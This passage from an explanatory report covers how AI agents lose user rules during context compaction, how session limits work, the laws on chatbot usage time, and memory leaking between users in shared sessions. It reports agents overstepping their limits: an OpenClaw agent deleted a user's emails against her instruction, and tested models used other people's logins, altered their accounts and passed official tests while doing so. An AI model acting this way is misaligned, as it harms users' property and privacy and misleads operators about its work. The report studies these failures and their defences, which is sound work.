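Whether a rule survives compaction depends on the product and on where the user put it. Chen reproduced the loss with several published tools for building agents. With the summariser in LangMem, a memory library, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of trials and GLM in 70%, although GLM had kept the rule when it wrote its own summaries in the main experiment. A component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only the latest messages always dropped the rule, and DeepSeek then broke it in all 20 trials. Microsoft's newer Agent Framework preserves system messages during compaction, which protects an operator's rules but not those a user types in the chat.

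The following table summarises what the makers of five products document about compaction.

| Product | Kept or reloaded | Earlier rule typed in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | System prompt, main instruction file, the agent's own notes | Only if the summary includes it |
| Claude developer interface | Recent turns, if the developer chooses | Only if the summary includes it or the developer adds it back |
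| OpenAI developer interface | Some settings and tool descriptions, possibly other items | Developers cannot check by reading the compacted item |
| OpenClaw | Workspace files and recent messages | Only if the summary includes it or the agent saves it to a file |
| Inspect | System messages and the original input | Only if the summary includes it |

#### Claude Code and the Claude interface

Claude Code comes close to pinning the rules in its main CLAUDE.md file. After compaction, it rereads that file and the agent's own notes from disk. Anthropic says that rules that apply only to certain files, and instruction files in subfolders, are lost until the agent next reads a matching file.

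That could leave salaries unprotected if a company attached the salary rule to its payroll folder. The rule would load when the agent opened the pay table, and compaction would remove it along with the table. If the summary kept Dana's salary, the agent could repeat it without reopening the payroll folder, so the rule would not reload. Anthropic advises moving a rule to the main instruction file, or no longer restricting it to particular files, if it needs to persist.

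After compaction, Claude Code reloads skills, which are instruction files for particular jobs, up to a limit of 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total. It cuts off the end of any file that is too long and drops the least recently used skills if together they exceed the total. A prohibition at the end of a long file could therefore disappear, which is why Anthropic recommends putting the most important instructions near the top.

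Users who start compaction themselves can also tell Claude Code what the summary should focus on, which helps if they remember the rule at that moment. Automatic compaction relies on what Anthropic calls a guess about what is important.

In May 2026, Anthropic published the default summarising prompt for developers who build their own agents. The summary is meant to let the model keep making progress on the task, and the prompt calls for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It does not mention standing rules. A model might well include a prohibition as something helpful, but the prompt steers it towards unfinished work, the tendency Chen blames for the losses.

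Anthropic's sample replacement prompt focuses on code snippets, variable names and technical decisions, so a developer who copied it would still need to add a line about rules. A more dependable option is to pause after the summary and insert the exact rule before the model continues. This amounts to pinning, but the developer has to build it. In that version, automatic compaction began at 150,000 tokens by default and could not begin below 50,000, well above the lengths in Chen's experiment.

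#### OpenAI

OpenAI returns the compacted conversation as an encrypted item, which it describes as "opaque" and not meant for people to read, so a developer can't look through it for the salary rule. The developer could ask the model to repeat its rules or send it a test request, but neither is as good as reading the text. It is safer to add the rule again after every compaction.

The documentation is more specific about tools. If a developer adds a tool partway through a conversation, automatic compaction keeps the tool's description, even after repeated compactions. Settings for reasoning effort and output format also carry over. OpenAI makes no comparable promise about a prohibition typed by a user. An agent could therefore keep its ability to look up employee records but lose the instruction that limited how it should use them, though OpenAI's summaries may in practice keep such instructions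 well.

#### OpenClaw

By default, OpenClaw now starts automatic compaction when a conversation comes within 20,000 tokens of the model's limit, and it keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens of messages intact. If an average email took 500 tokens, 40 emails would be enough to move an instruction like Yue's out of the messages kept intact.

OpenClaw also prompts the model to save important notes to disk shortly before compaction. With a 200,000-token window, the prompt would come at 176,000 tokens and compaction at 180,000. But one large batch of emails could take the conversation from below 176,000 straight past the limit. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by one of the program's maintainers, warns that OpenClaw then compacts everything at once without saving notes first. The guide recommends reserving 40,000 tokens instead of 20,000, so that the prompt comes at 156,000.

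Even a rule saved in the notes may not return to the conversation. The notes go into a daily log, and according to VelvetShark, OpenClaw does not reload that log after compaction. The agent has to search for it, and an agent that has lost a rule has little reason to look for one. The summary does preserve file paths and identifiers, so the location of a pay table could outlast the instruction not to disclose its contents.

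The guide mainly advises putting lasting rules in the workspace files, which OpenClaw reloads from disk. After the deletions, Yue's agent did this itself, writing in its memory file that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. If a rule applies only to the next job, the guide suggests compacting first and then giving the instruction, which leaves as much time as possible before the next summary could drop it.

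None of this shows exactly what happened to Yue. The current documentation describes a later version of OpenClaw, and the maintainers fixed several compaction bugs in late February 2026, around the time of the incident. VelvetShark accepts her explanation but offers no log or summary to support it.

The guide also cautions that "Prompts aren't enforcement", and recommends permission checks and limits on tools for anything that matters. If Yue's agent had been able to read her inbox but not delete from it, her emails would have been safe even after it lost the instruction. The company could also remove the office assistant's access to the pay table once the budget is finished. The assistant then couldn't look up Dana's salary, but it could still repeat the figure if the summary had kept it.

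## Limits on session length, from Bing Chat to current agents

An operator can avoid compaction by ending a session before the conversation gets long enough to need a summary. In February 2023, Microsoft limited the chatbot it had just added to its search engine, Bing, to five turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft announced the limits in *The new Bing & Edge*, a notice to people testing the chatbot, and explained that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model."

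After the fifth turn, Bing asked the user to start a new topic. Clicking a broom icon cleared the context, so the model began the next session without the earlier messages. According to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*, the limits followed many reports of bad conversations, with behaviour ranging from gaslighting to accidental racism. Microsoft said it had not expected people to chat for so long.

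Microsoft said its data showed that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, which is 25 turns if each turn has two messages. These figures suggest that the cap would inconvenience few people. They don't show at what length the model became confused, so they can't explain why Microsoft chose five turns over four or ten.

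Five days later, Microsoft relaxed the cap to six turns per session and 60 per day. It said it would soon raise the daily limit to 100 and stop counting ordinary searches towards it. The higher daily limit let people use Bing more, but the model would still never have more than six turns in its context.

Microsoft's notice does not compare the chatbot's replies before and after the cap. Gamage's experiment gives a rough idea of how much a short session can help. Ending the session after five turns would have avoided most of Mistral's decline on the bullet-point rule, provided the next session included the rule. However, the model was already breaking the rule fairly often by the fifth turn.

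Bing Chat was also an easy case for a session limit, because someone who loses a conversation about holiday destinations can search again. In the salary example, the rule appears at turn 2 and the pay table at turn 4. A five-turn cap would clear both from the context, and the question about Dana's pay at turn 30 would fall at the end of the sixth session. If the assistant could still open the spreadsheet, it could look up the answer, with no rule in its context against doing so.

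### What different limits control

A cap on turns suits an agent less well than a search chatbot, because an agent can do a lot of work in one turn. The office assistant might open 20 files before replying to a request to prepare next year's budget. Operators can limit several other quantities, and the table gives documented values where they exist.

| Limit on | Example | What it stops | What it leaves in place |
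|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | Bing Chat, February 2023: 5 per session, then 6 | Long exchanges of messages | Large files read within one turn |
| Tokens | Claude developer interface: automatic compaction at 150,000 by default | Further growth of the context | A summary and the source files |
| Idle time | Anthropic's stored threads: 5 minutes; OpenClaw: optional, length set by the operator | Someone resuming an old conversation | Sessions in constant use |
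| Age of the session | OpenClaw: reset at 4:00 a.m. each day | Conversations that continue for days | Everything the agent does before the reset |
| Spending | An amount the operator chooses | Runaway bills | Everything already in the history |
| Stored history | OpenAI responses: 30 days by default; OpenClaw: a warning only, by default | Old copies building up | Memory files and original documents |

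#### Tokens

A token limit measures the amount of text directly, so a large spreadsheet counts for more than a one-line question. Its effect depends on what the software does when the conversation reaches the limit. Anthropic's and OpenClaw's automatic thresholds trigger compaction, and the session continues from a summary that may omit the rule. Ending the session at the same point would lose more of the conversation, but the user would know that the assistant was starting again.

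The default thresholds are also far above the lengths at which some models stopped following rules. Gamage's suggested budget for Mistral was a tenth of Anthropic's default and well below the lowest threshold Anthropic accepts, so a developer who wanted a limit that strict would have to build it into the application.

#### Idle time and daily resets

OpenClaw's optional idle reset starts a new session after a period without real interaction with a user or channel. Scheduled jobs and the agent's automatic check-ins don't restart the timer. Otherwise, an agent that checked a mailbox every half hour would never count as idle.

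An idle reset makes it less likely that someone will resume last week's conversation with a pay table still in it. It doesn't limit a session in constant use, where a long context is most likely to build up. It can also remove a rule without the user noticing. If the head of personnel gave her instruction at 9:00 and then spent two hours in a meeting, a 60-minute idle limit would put her in a new session when she returned, and she would probably assume that the assistant still had the rule.

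By default, OpenClaw also starts a new session at 4:00 a.m. by the host computer's clock. A session that begins at 4:05 a.m. can last almost 24 hours, while one that begins at 3:55 a.m. lasts five minutes. The reset time suits an office in the same time zone as the computer, but in December, 4:00 a.m. on a server in London is 3:00 p.m. in Sydney, where the reset could interrupt someone's work.

If an operator turns on both resets, the session ends at whichever comes first. The default daily reset does not apply to sessions that run through a model provider's own command-line program. Those sessions continue until someone resets them, unless the operator sets a timer.

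A daily reset is too slow to stop an agent that is doing damage. At 6:03 p.m., Summer Yue was trying to stop her agent from deleting emails, about ten hours before a 4:00 a.m. reset would have taken effect. A limit on how long the agent can work on one request would be more useful, since it could halt a bulk deletion after a few minutes.

Users can start a new session themselves by typing "/new" or "/reset", and "/status" shows how much of the context window the conversation has filled. The head of personnel could reset the session manually as soon as she finished the budget, which would be better timed than any automatic reset.

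When OpenClaw resets a session, it clears the messages and also discards any waiting notices from background tasks, which would otherwise appear in the first prompt of the new session. A notice about the budget, for instance, could carry old information into a conversation that was supposed to start empty.

#### Spending

A spending limit stops an agent when its bill reaches a set amount. Because the software resends the history with every request, one long session reaches the limit sooner than several short ones. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens. The model would process 1,275,000 tokens in one session of 50 turns (1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50)), compared with 150,000 in ten sessions of five turns. Without the session cap, the daily allowance on Bing in its first week could have cost more than eight times as much.

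A spending limit discourages long sessions, but the amount is unrelated to when a model stops following a rule. If the provider halved its prices, the same limit would allow a longer conversation. The limit can also stop an agent halfway through a job, after it has sent only some of the letters in a batch. When someone adds more money and lets the agent continue, everything it has read is still in the history.

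#### Stored transcripts

A reset changes the model's input, but the old conversation may still be on the computer. OpenClaw saves a transcript of each session as a file. Its clean-up function only reports what it would remove unless the operator switches it to "enforce". The sample settings for that mode are 30 days and 500 sessions.

The pay table could therefore disappear from the conversation at 4:00 a.m. but remain in a transcript for months. An assistant with permission to read the transcript folder could still find Dana's salary after the company had removed its access to the original spreadsheet. An operator who relies on resets for confidentiality also has to restrict access to the transcripts or delete them.

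Deleting transcripts makes it harder for an operator to work out why an agent disclosed something. It may be impossible to tell, for example, whether the model ignored the salary rule or never received it. Keeping transcripts for a few weeks in a place the agent can't read would preserve that evidence.

### Choosing a limit for the salary assistant

The company could set its limit by testing the salary rule itself. Suppose it wants the assistant to disclose someone's pay in at most 2% of requests from people without permission. In this invented example, testers ask for Dana's salary at four different points in simulated conversations, with 200 trials at each point.

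| Turn | Disclosures in 200 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 2 | 1% |
| 15 | 8 | 4% |
| 20 | 30 | 15% |

The failure rate rises from 1% at turn 10 to 4% at turn 15, so a straight line between the two results reaches 2% at 10 + (2 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1) × 5, or about turn 11.7. Gamage calculates safe turn depth the same way, but for a failure rate of 50%.

The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two disclosures. The true rate at turn 10 could plausibly be as high as about 3%, the upper bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The company therefore runs 1,000 trials at turn 10 and finds ten disclosures. The observed rate is still 1%, but the upper bound is now 1.7%, so the company can set a ten-turn session limit with more confidence.

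#### Adding a token budget

The test conversations contained a system prompt of 2,000 tokens, a pay table of 6,000 and about 600 tokens per turn, so they reached 14,000 tokens by turn 10. A real conversation could reach that length in far fewer turns, and the test did not measure how well the rule holds in a longer context.

The company therefore ends each session at ten turns or 14,000 tokens, whichever comes first. If the assistant opened a 5,000-token report at turn 6, the conversation would reach 16,600 tokens and the session would end. Gamage's results left it unclear whether turns or tokens matter more, which is a good reason to limit both.

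#### The cost of restarting

Restarting saves tokens. With the same figures, and the pay table in the context from turn 4, one session of 30 turns would process about 501,000 tokens. Three sessions of ten turns would process about 201,000 if only the first needed the pay table. The saving would shrink if the assistant had to reload long documents after each restart.

The more serious drawback is that someone has to supply the rule again. Suppose the head of personnel has to retype it and forgets 5% of the time. Chen's models took a prohibited action in 47% of trials when they had no rule. If the salary assistant behaved similarly, missing rules alone would lead it to answer about 2.4% of prohibited requests in the later sessions (0.05 × 0.47), which exceeds the company's limit.

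Shortening the sessions would make this worse. Thirty turns require two restarts with a ten-turn limit and five with a five-turn limit, which raises the chance that at least one session lacks the rule from about 10% to 23%. The company should therefore have the software add the rule to every new session before considering a shorter limit.

A fixed turn limit can also end a session too early or too late. A ten-turn limit might interrupt work on the budget, or might leave the pay table in the context while the assistant books train tickets. It would be better to end the session when the budget is finished and use the ten-turn limit as a backstop.

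### Legal limits on time

Lawmakers have set limits for a different reason, to keep people from spending too long with a chatbot or coming to depend on it. Their rules are based on how long someone has been chatting, regardless of the length of the context. At one turn a minute, a user could reach 120 turns before a two-hour reminder and 180 before a three-hour one, but *SEQUOR* found large drops in accuracy within 50 turns.

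The rules mostly concern companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or another personal relationship.

| Rule | Who it protects | Time limit or reminder | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | All users | Reminder about usage time after every two hours of continuous use | 15 July 2026 |
| New York's Article 47 | All personal users | Notice at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human | 5 November 2025 |
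| California's SB 243 | Users known to be minors | Reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | January 2026 |
| California's SB 1119 | Minors, and all users if the operator does not determine their ages | By default, one hour per session and two hours per day | 1 July 2027 |

#### China's two-hour reminder

Five Chinese government agencies issued the Interim Measures in April 2026. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 18 requires providers to label AI-generated content and tell users they are dealing with AI, not a person. Under the same article, a provider that notices signs of excessive dependence or addiction must prominently remind the user that the content comes from AI. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also remind users to watch the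 time.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), an English summary, lists both reminders as responses to signs of dependence. But in the full text, the two-hour reminder depends only on continuous use. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* also treats it as applying to users of any age.

The Measures cover services for the public that imitate a person's personality and communication style and offer sustained emotional interaction. Article 2 excludes work assistants, customer service and research tools that don't involve such interaction. The salary assistant should be exempt, since it helps with budgets and only the company's staff can use it. Just Security gives a writing assistant that becomes someone's confidant as an example of a product the rules don't clearly classify.

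A provider can deliver the reminder in the conversation or as a pop-up, and the user can carry on afterwards. Article 18 does not require the provider to clear the context. Under other articles, the provider must stop promptly when a user asks to leave and may not use further conversation to keep them there. Users must also be able to copy and delete their chat history, which gives them more control over stored data than a reminder does.

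China's largest AI companies went beyond adding reminders. ByteDance's Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen about 166 million. In early July, both companies said they would close user-built personas, around the date the Measures took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so on 30 June. Just Security describes people mourning the loss of personas modelled on dead relatives, and parents relieved by the closures.

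Those reactions concern the loss of the personas, so they don't show whether a reminder after two hours changes how long users stay. The Measures could eventually produce some evidence, because they require providers to include usage time in the safety assessments they file with regulators. But a fall in average use after July would be hard to attribute to the reminders, because the personas disappeared at the same time.

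#### Three-hour reminders in New York and California

New York and California both require a notice every three hours, but the required messages differ. New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires an operator to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must do this at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The notice does not have to suggest a break.

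New York's notice applies to adults as well as children, but only on systems that meet a narrow definition of an AI companion. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, an AI companion retains information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. Because the definition joins these features with "and", a company could argue that it excludes a chatbot without memory of earlier sessions. The law also excludes systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity, and this exclusion would cover the salary assistant.

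California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires break reminders, but only for users the operator knows are minors. The operator must also tell these users in the reminder that the chatbot is not human. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, internal research and similar purposes, so the exclusion may not cover a general assistant that helps with spreadsheets but also talks with users about loneliness.

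According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, people can sue under California's law, but only the attorney general can seek penalties under New York's. Neither law requires operators to measure whether users take a break after a reminder, and OpenAI's announcement of break reminders in ChatGPT included no figures on this.

#### California's move to time limits

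California has since decided to replace the reminder for minors with limits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the new law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is also known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued OpenAI. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law.

From 1 July 2027, a child's account must have default limits of one hour per continuous session and two hours per day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) shows that only a parent can change these settings, and nobody can if no parent's account is linked to the child's. An operator that does not determine users' ages must apply the protections to everyone, so adults could face the same limits until the operator knows that they are not children.

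Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks. The law's limit of two hours a day would have allowed 42 hours, but it would not have applied to Brooks, who was an adult in Canada. The limit also covers only chatbots from the same operator, so he might have switched to another company's chatbot when his time ran out.

SB 1119 removes the three-hour reminder from the existing law, and the amended section has no later start date of its own. If that change takes effect on 1 January 2027, as is usual for California bills signed this year, the state could have no reminder requirement for the six months before the new time limits begin.

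The law does not apply to an entity that provides a companion chatbot only to its employees, contractors or other personnel for use at work.

#### Memory limits for minors

SB 1119 also requires operators to turn off persistent memory by default. It defines persistent memory as using earlier conversations in later ones, but exempts a stored conversation that a child aged 16 or over chooses to continue, as long as the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile. A 17-year-old whose hour is up could therefore return the next day to the same history, including any replies in which the model had drifted. Younger children would seemingly have to start over, much as Bing's users did.

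The provision for older children covers the problem in the drift experiments. It requires an operator to have effective guardrails against the "degradation" of its safety measures before giving a child of 16 or over persistent memory by default. The law gives "limits on multiturn conversations" as an example of a suitable technical control but does not set a number of turns, so an operator would still have to find one by testing, as in the salary example.

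New York has gone further in restricting how chatbots use old information. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. The law bans a list of features for minors and for users whose age the operator has not checked. It takes effect on 1 January, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $25,000 per violation.

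One of the banned features is using information about someone's health, well-being or personal matters that the chatbot acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session. If a 15-year-old mentioned an eating disorder at 8:00 a.m., the chatbot could not use that information at 9:00 p.m., even in the same conversation. Since the software normally resends the whole history, the operator would have to remove the old message or otherwise prevent the model from using it.

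The new law covers more chatbots than New York's earlier one because its definition includes any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language. Systems for internal business use are exempt. Customer service and productivity tools are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics, so this exemption usually excludes general-purpose assistants.

A strict memory limit can also remove information that would protect the user. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to carry a warning about suicide between chats. California's definition of persistent memory excludes information needed for a child's safety, so ChatGPT could still use such notes there. Read literally, New York's 12-hour rule would stop ChatGPT from using the same note for a 15-year-old in a new session, unless regulators or another provision allowed it.

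## A session shared by several people: OpenClaw's default setting

Session scope determines which people and channels share a session. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, by default puts all direct messages into a single session, whoever sends them. If the head of personnel goes through the pay table in a private chat with an assistant that has this default, and a colleague then opens his own private chat with it, the assistant adds his question to a history that already contains everyone's salary. A time limit doesn't prevent this if the colleague writes before the session ends.

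### How OpenClaw assigns messages

OpenClaw chooses a session based on where a message came from. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Session management*, each group chat has its own session, and so does each room or channel in an app such as Slack. A scheduled job starts a new session every time it runs. Direct messages all go to one "main" session, except for some types of Slack conversation.

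This default suits one person who uses several apps. She can ask for something on WhatsApp and carry on in Telegram, and the agent will still have the earlier messages.

However, the guide warns that if several people can write to the agent, Alice's private messages "would be visible to Bob." An early-2026 version of the guide from openskynet, a program derived from OpenClaw, gives a fuller example. Bob messages an agent that Alice has been using and asks, "What were we talking about?" The model may answer from Alice's messages. Bob needs no technical skill to cause this, and he may not know that Alice uses the agent.

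Operators can choose from four settings. Suppose Alice writes to two of a company's WhatsApp numbers and also on Signal, always from the same phone number, while Bob writes to one of the WhatsApp numbers.

| Setting | Direct messages share a session if they come from | Sessions in this example |
|---|---|---|
| main (default) | Anyone | 1 |
| per-peer | The same sender, on any app | 2 |
| per-channel-peer (recommended) | The same sender on the same app | 3 |
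| per-account-channel-peer | The same sender on the same app, writing to the same account | 4 |

All three alternatives to the default keep Bob out of Alice's session. They differ in which of Alice's own messages share a session. If one WhatsApp number is for customers and another is for staff, only the last setting keeps what she wrote to the staff number out of her session on the customer number. Operators can also link one person's accounts so that they share a session, but a mistaken link could put two people in the same session.

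### The default since spring 2026

The default has not changed. It was "main" in OpenClaw's April guide and in the July and November editions of its *Session management*. But according to the early-2026 text in openskynet, the command-line set-up program selected "per-channel-peer" unless the operator had already chosen a scope. Some operators may therefore have had separate sessions without asking for them. It is unclear whether the current set-up program does this.

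Shared sessions have also become riskier. The 4:00 a.m. reset was on by default in April and July, but by November OpenClaw reset sessions automatically only if the operator turned this on. A message Alice wrote on Monday would once have left the context by Tuesday morning, but now it stays until someone resets the session or compaction removes it. However, OpenClaw's clean-up function now removes old stored session records after 30 days by default, whereas it used to only report them.

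### What separate sessions still share

Separate sessions divide the conversation history, but an agent can still carry information between them through OpenClaw's workspace memory files, which belong to the agent rather than to any one session. If the assistant saved Dana's salary there while working with the head of personnel, it could find the figure while helping the colleague.

OpenClaw also has two optional settings, both off by default. One lets an agent search its other private conversations for relevant material. The guide recommends this only for a personal or fully trusted agent. On a staff assistant, it could bring the head of personnel's chat into the colleague's session, even though the two have separate sessions. The other, newer setting sends a group's messages to the main session, so the agent would answer questions in a team room with the owner's private messages in its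 context and post its replies to the room.

GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (February 2026) described a flaw in the tools an agent uses to list and read sessions. When several people shared an agent, those tools could expose one person's transcript in another's session. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.15 with a setting that limits which sessions the tools can reach. The advisory rated the severity moderate and the risk to most single-user installations low.

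OpenClaw's security guide says that the label assigning a message to a session is "not per-user auth". The label organises conversations but doesn't check what someone is allowed to see. For people who may be hostile to one another, the guide recommends running separate copies of OpenClaw's server program under different computer accounts or on different machines. That is a lot of work for an office that only needs to stop people seeing each other's salaries, but it separates files and permissions as well as chats.

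Group chats need a different solution, because everyone in the group shares one session and can ask about anything the agent has opened there.

### One person's instructions applied to someone else

Sharing a session can also cause mistakes that don't involve revealing a secret. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, tested whether an agent would apply one person's way of working to another person's request. In their example, user A asks how many patients there were last year, and the agent correctly answers 0. User B asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers 2 and saves the explanation. When user C asks A's question, the agent applies B's definition and wrongly answers 2.

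The experiments used GPT-4o in two systems, EHRAgent and MURMUR. EHRAgent writes database queries about hospital patients and keeps earlier questions and solutions in a shared memory. The team tested it on MIMIC-III and eICU, two collections of intensive-care records. MURMUR simulates a Slack workspace in which the agent sees everyone's past requests.

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for one user but could cause an error for another. They paired each with up to three related tasks that the agent could do correctly without the convention, and ran each pair three times. They also tested a remedy in which a language model rewrote each interaction before the system saved it, keeping the general task and the facts but removing personal preferences and definitions. If the model couldn't separate the two, the system saved nothing.

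The table shows the percentage of runs in which the convention affected the other user's result, before and after the team added this remedy.

| Type of convention | Example | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a term | "Last year" means the past 12 months | 59 → 28 | 89 → 63 | 83 → 0 |
| Treatment of data | Round costs to whole numbers | 69 → 47 | 67 → 7 | 20 → 7 |
| Way of working | Skip messages with links when counting | 44 → 41 | 64 → 50 | 67 → 7 |
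| All types | | 60 → 41 | 71 → 33 | 57 → 6 |

Rewriting worked well in Slack because the shared history was ordinary text. EHRAgent also saved the code for each solution, and rewriting did not fully clean that code. For example, rewriting could remove the words "round to the nearest whole number" from a note but leave the rounding function in the query. EHRAgent relied more on saved code with MIMIC-III, where queries often combine several tables and are harder to write from scratch.

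Users would have had trouble noticing many of these errors. In eICU, 98% of the failures before rewriting were wrong answers that looked normal, and 2% were missing answers. In MIMIC-III, 59% were wrong answers.

The researchers designed the conventions to conflict with later tasks, so the overall rates of 57% to 71% measure what happens once such a conflict exists, not what happens in ordinary office use. Some comparisons between types rest on only three conventions each. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at recognising that a definition was meant for one person.

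For the salary assistant, the most dangerous convention to pass on would be a permission. The head of personnel might rightly tell it, "You can give me the full figures." But if the agent saves this as "give full salary figures on request", the colleague can get them too. Yang and colleagues did not test permissions. They suggest storing each item with its user, task and scope, which would help here, provided the agent or its software checks those details before reusing the item.

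### Pooled memory and other people's logins

A memory store can expose one person's information even if each person has a separate session. Lin and colleagues summarise MemLeak, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, in which an agent searched one pool of memories for all its users and sometimes retrieved another user's entries. Three changes could each block this path:

- giving each user a separate store
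- searching only entries labelled as belonging to the current user
- checking the owner of each retrieved entry before the model receives it

The users in MemLeak were synthetic, so the study is better evidence about how the leak happens than about how often it happens in real products.

An agent that retrieves someone else's entry won't necessarily act on it. Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Credential Is It?*, using login details in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps with 99 users. They put 763 past logins into one memory store and had software retrieve five notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, those notes included another user's login. But DeepSeek Flash used another person's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes appeared as facts about the current user.

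That is less reassuring for salaries than for logins. The agent has to sign in and use the account to misuse a password, but it can disclose Dana's salary just by repeating a figure already in its context.

Next, So and colleagues made misuse much more likely by replacing the user's own login for one app with another person's valid login and presenting it as the user's record. All seven models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-6, used that login in 80% to 94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. With email accounts, the models often just read the other person's messages, which breaches confidentiality even though it leaves the account unchanged.

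In 29 of these runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official test while using someone else's account, so the run would have looked successful to an operator. One agent bought the right earbuds with another person's saved card.

The wording of the memory had a large effect. The next table shows, for two of the models, how many of 35 runs used the wrong account.

| What the researchers changed | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
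|---|---|---|
| Nothing: another person's login, no owner named | 31 | 31 |
| Added the owner's name at the end of the line | 23 | 28 |
| Told the agent to use only the requester's logins | 13 | 25 |
| Put the owner's name at the start of the line | 4 | 3 |
| Wrote the note as "Earlier session for [owner]" | 0 | 1 |
| Added the user's own login alongside the other one | 1 | 0 |

The fifth row also changed the format of the note. In a stricter comparison that changed only whether the note named the login's owner, misuse fell from 92 of 305 runs to one. Putting the owner's name beside the login was much more effective than a general instruction to use only the requester's logins. If the same holds for other information, recording whose salary a note contains and who supplied it should work better than relying on one general rule about salaries.

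When the researchers wrongly named the requester as the owner at the start of the line, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 32 runs and Claude in 30. The name is only text that an agent or a user could get wrong, so it has to come from the account the person signed in with. Removing other people's notes is safer. In one test, a filter that did this cut DeepSeek's misuse from 35 of 60 runs to none. It also left the memory empty for at least 44 of the 60 tasks, because most of the retrieved notes had belonged to someone else.

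### A rule based on everyone present

Recording who owns a memory entry is not enough to keep it private in a group chat. Lin and colleagues propose that a memory search should return only entries that the person asking may see. If Alice asks a question in the group, an entry from her private chat would pass that test, and Bob, who is also in the group, would read the answer.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule that takes account of everyone who can read the conversation. The software may add a stored item to the model's context only if:

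V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

- F is the stored item.
- Aud(F) is the item's audience, meaning everyone who was present when the agent recorded it.
- C is the current conversation.
- V(C) is everyone who can see that conversation now.
- The symbol ⊆ means that everyone in the first set is also in the second.

Everyone present now must have been in the original audience. The software applies this rule before the model receives any text, so the result doesn't depend on the model's discretion.

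Suppose an agent works for an owner, who counts as present in all its conversations, and also talks to Alice and Bob. The agent recorded an item in a private chat with Alice, so the item's audience is {owner, Alice}. If Alice later writes to the agent privately, the viewers are the same two people, and the software can use the item. In a group chat with Alice and Bob, the viewers are {owner, Alice, Bob}. The software leaves the item out because Bob was not in the original audience.

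The same test gives these results for items recorded in other conversations:

| Where the agent recorded the item | Owner alone | Chat with Alice | Chat with Bob | Group of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the owner alone | Use | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| In a chat with Alice | Use | Use | Withhold | Withhold |
| In a chat with Bob | Use | Withhold | Use | Withhold |
| In the group of all three | Use | Use | Use | Use |

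The agent can use more information when fewer people are present. Alice can ask in her private chat about something from the group chat, which OpenClaw's separate sessions alone would not allow. The agent can't use information from her private chat in the group. If the software can't determine who is present, it uses only public items.

If the head of personnel is the owner, the pay figures she discussed alone with the agent would stay out of the colleague's chat and every group. But the rule covers only stored memory, so the company would still need to restrict access to the spreadsheet.

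The rule also limits what planted information can do. Bob could write a false note in the group chat, and the agent might use it later when talking to the owner. But the note's audience would stay the same, and its content could not give Bob access to anything recorded without him. The rule would also prevent a definition Bob gave in his private chat from affecting Alice's results, but not one he gave in a group with her.

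#### The 79 scenarios

Liu tested the rule in 79 synthetic scenarios, including planted notes, conflicting evidence about who was present, and attempts to obtain private facts. No forbidden item entered the model's context. In all 16 cases designed to test the fallback, the software used only public items, as intended.

The zero follows from how the rule works. Software that correctly excludes every item with the wrong audience will have no such items in the context, and testing more than 79 scenarios would not change that. Liu acknowledges that the result holds "by construction". The comparison system's failures also follow from its design, because it had no rule about audiences and Liu defined it to include the forbidden items.

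The test can still catch programming errors. An agent may retrieve memories in several ways, and a single one that skips the audience check would cause a leak. Liu examined three kinds of memory store and found that each applied the check before the model received the text. One kind of search also gave the same "not found" reply whether an item was missing or off limits, which prevents someone from learning that a private record exists. However, the scenarios put no test data in one of the stores, a knowledge graph that records how people and facts are connected.

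The scenarios also can't show whether the software will identify people correctly in real use. The rule relies on the messaging app to list everyone in a conversation. If the app omits Bob, the software could apply the rule correctly and still use Alice's private item in front of him. Liu leaves forged lists and out-of-date audience labels to future work.

#### What the rule withholds

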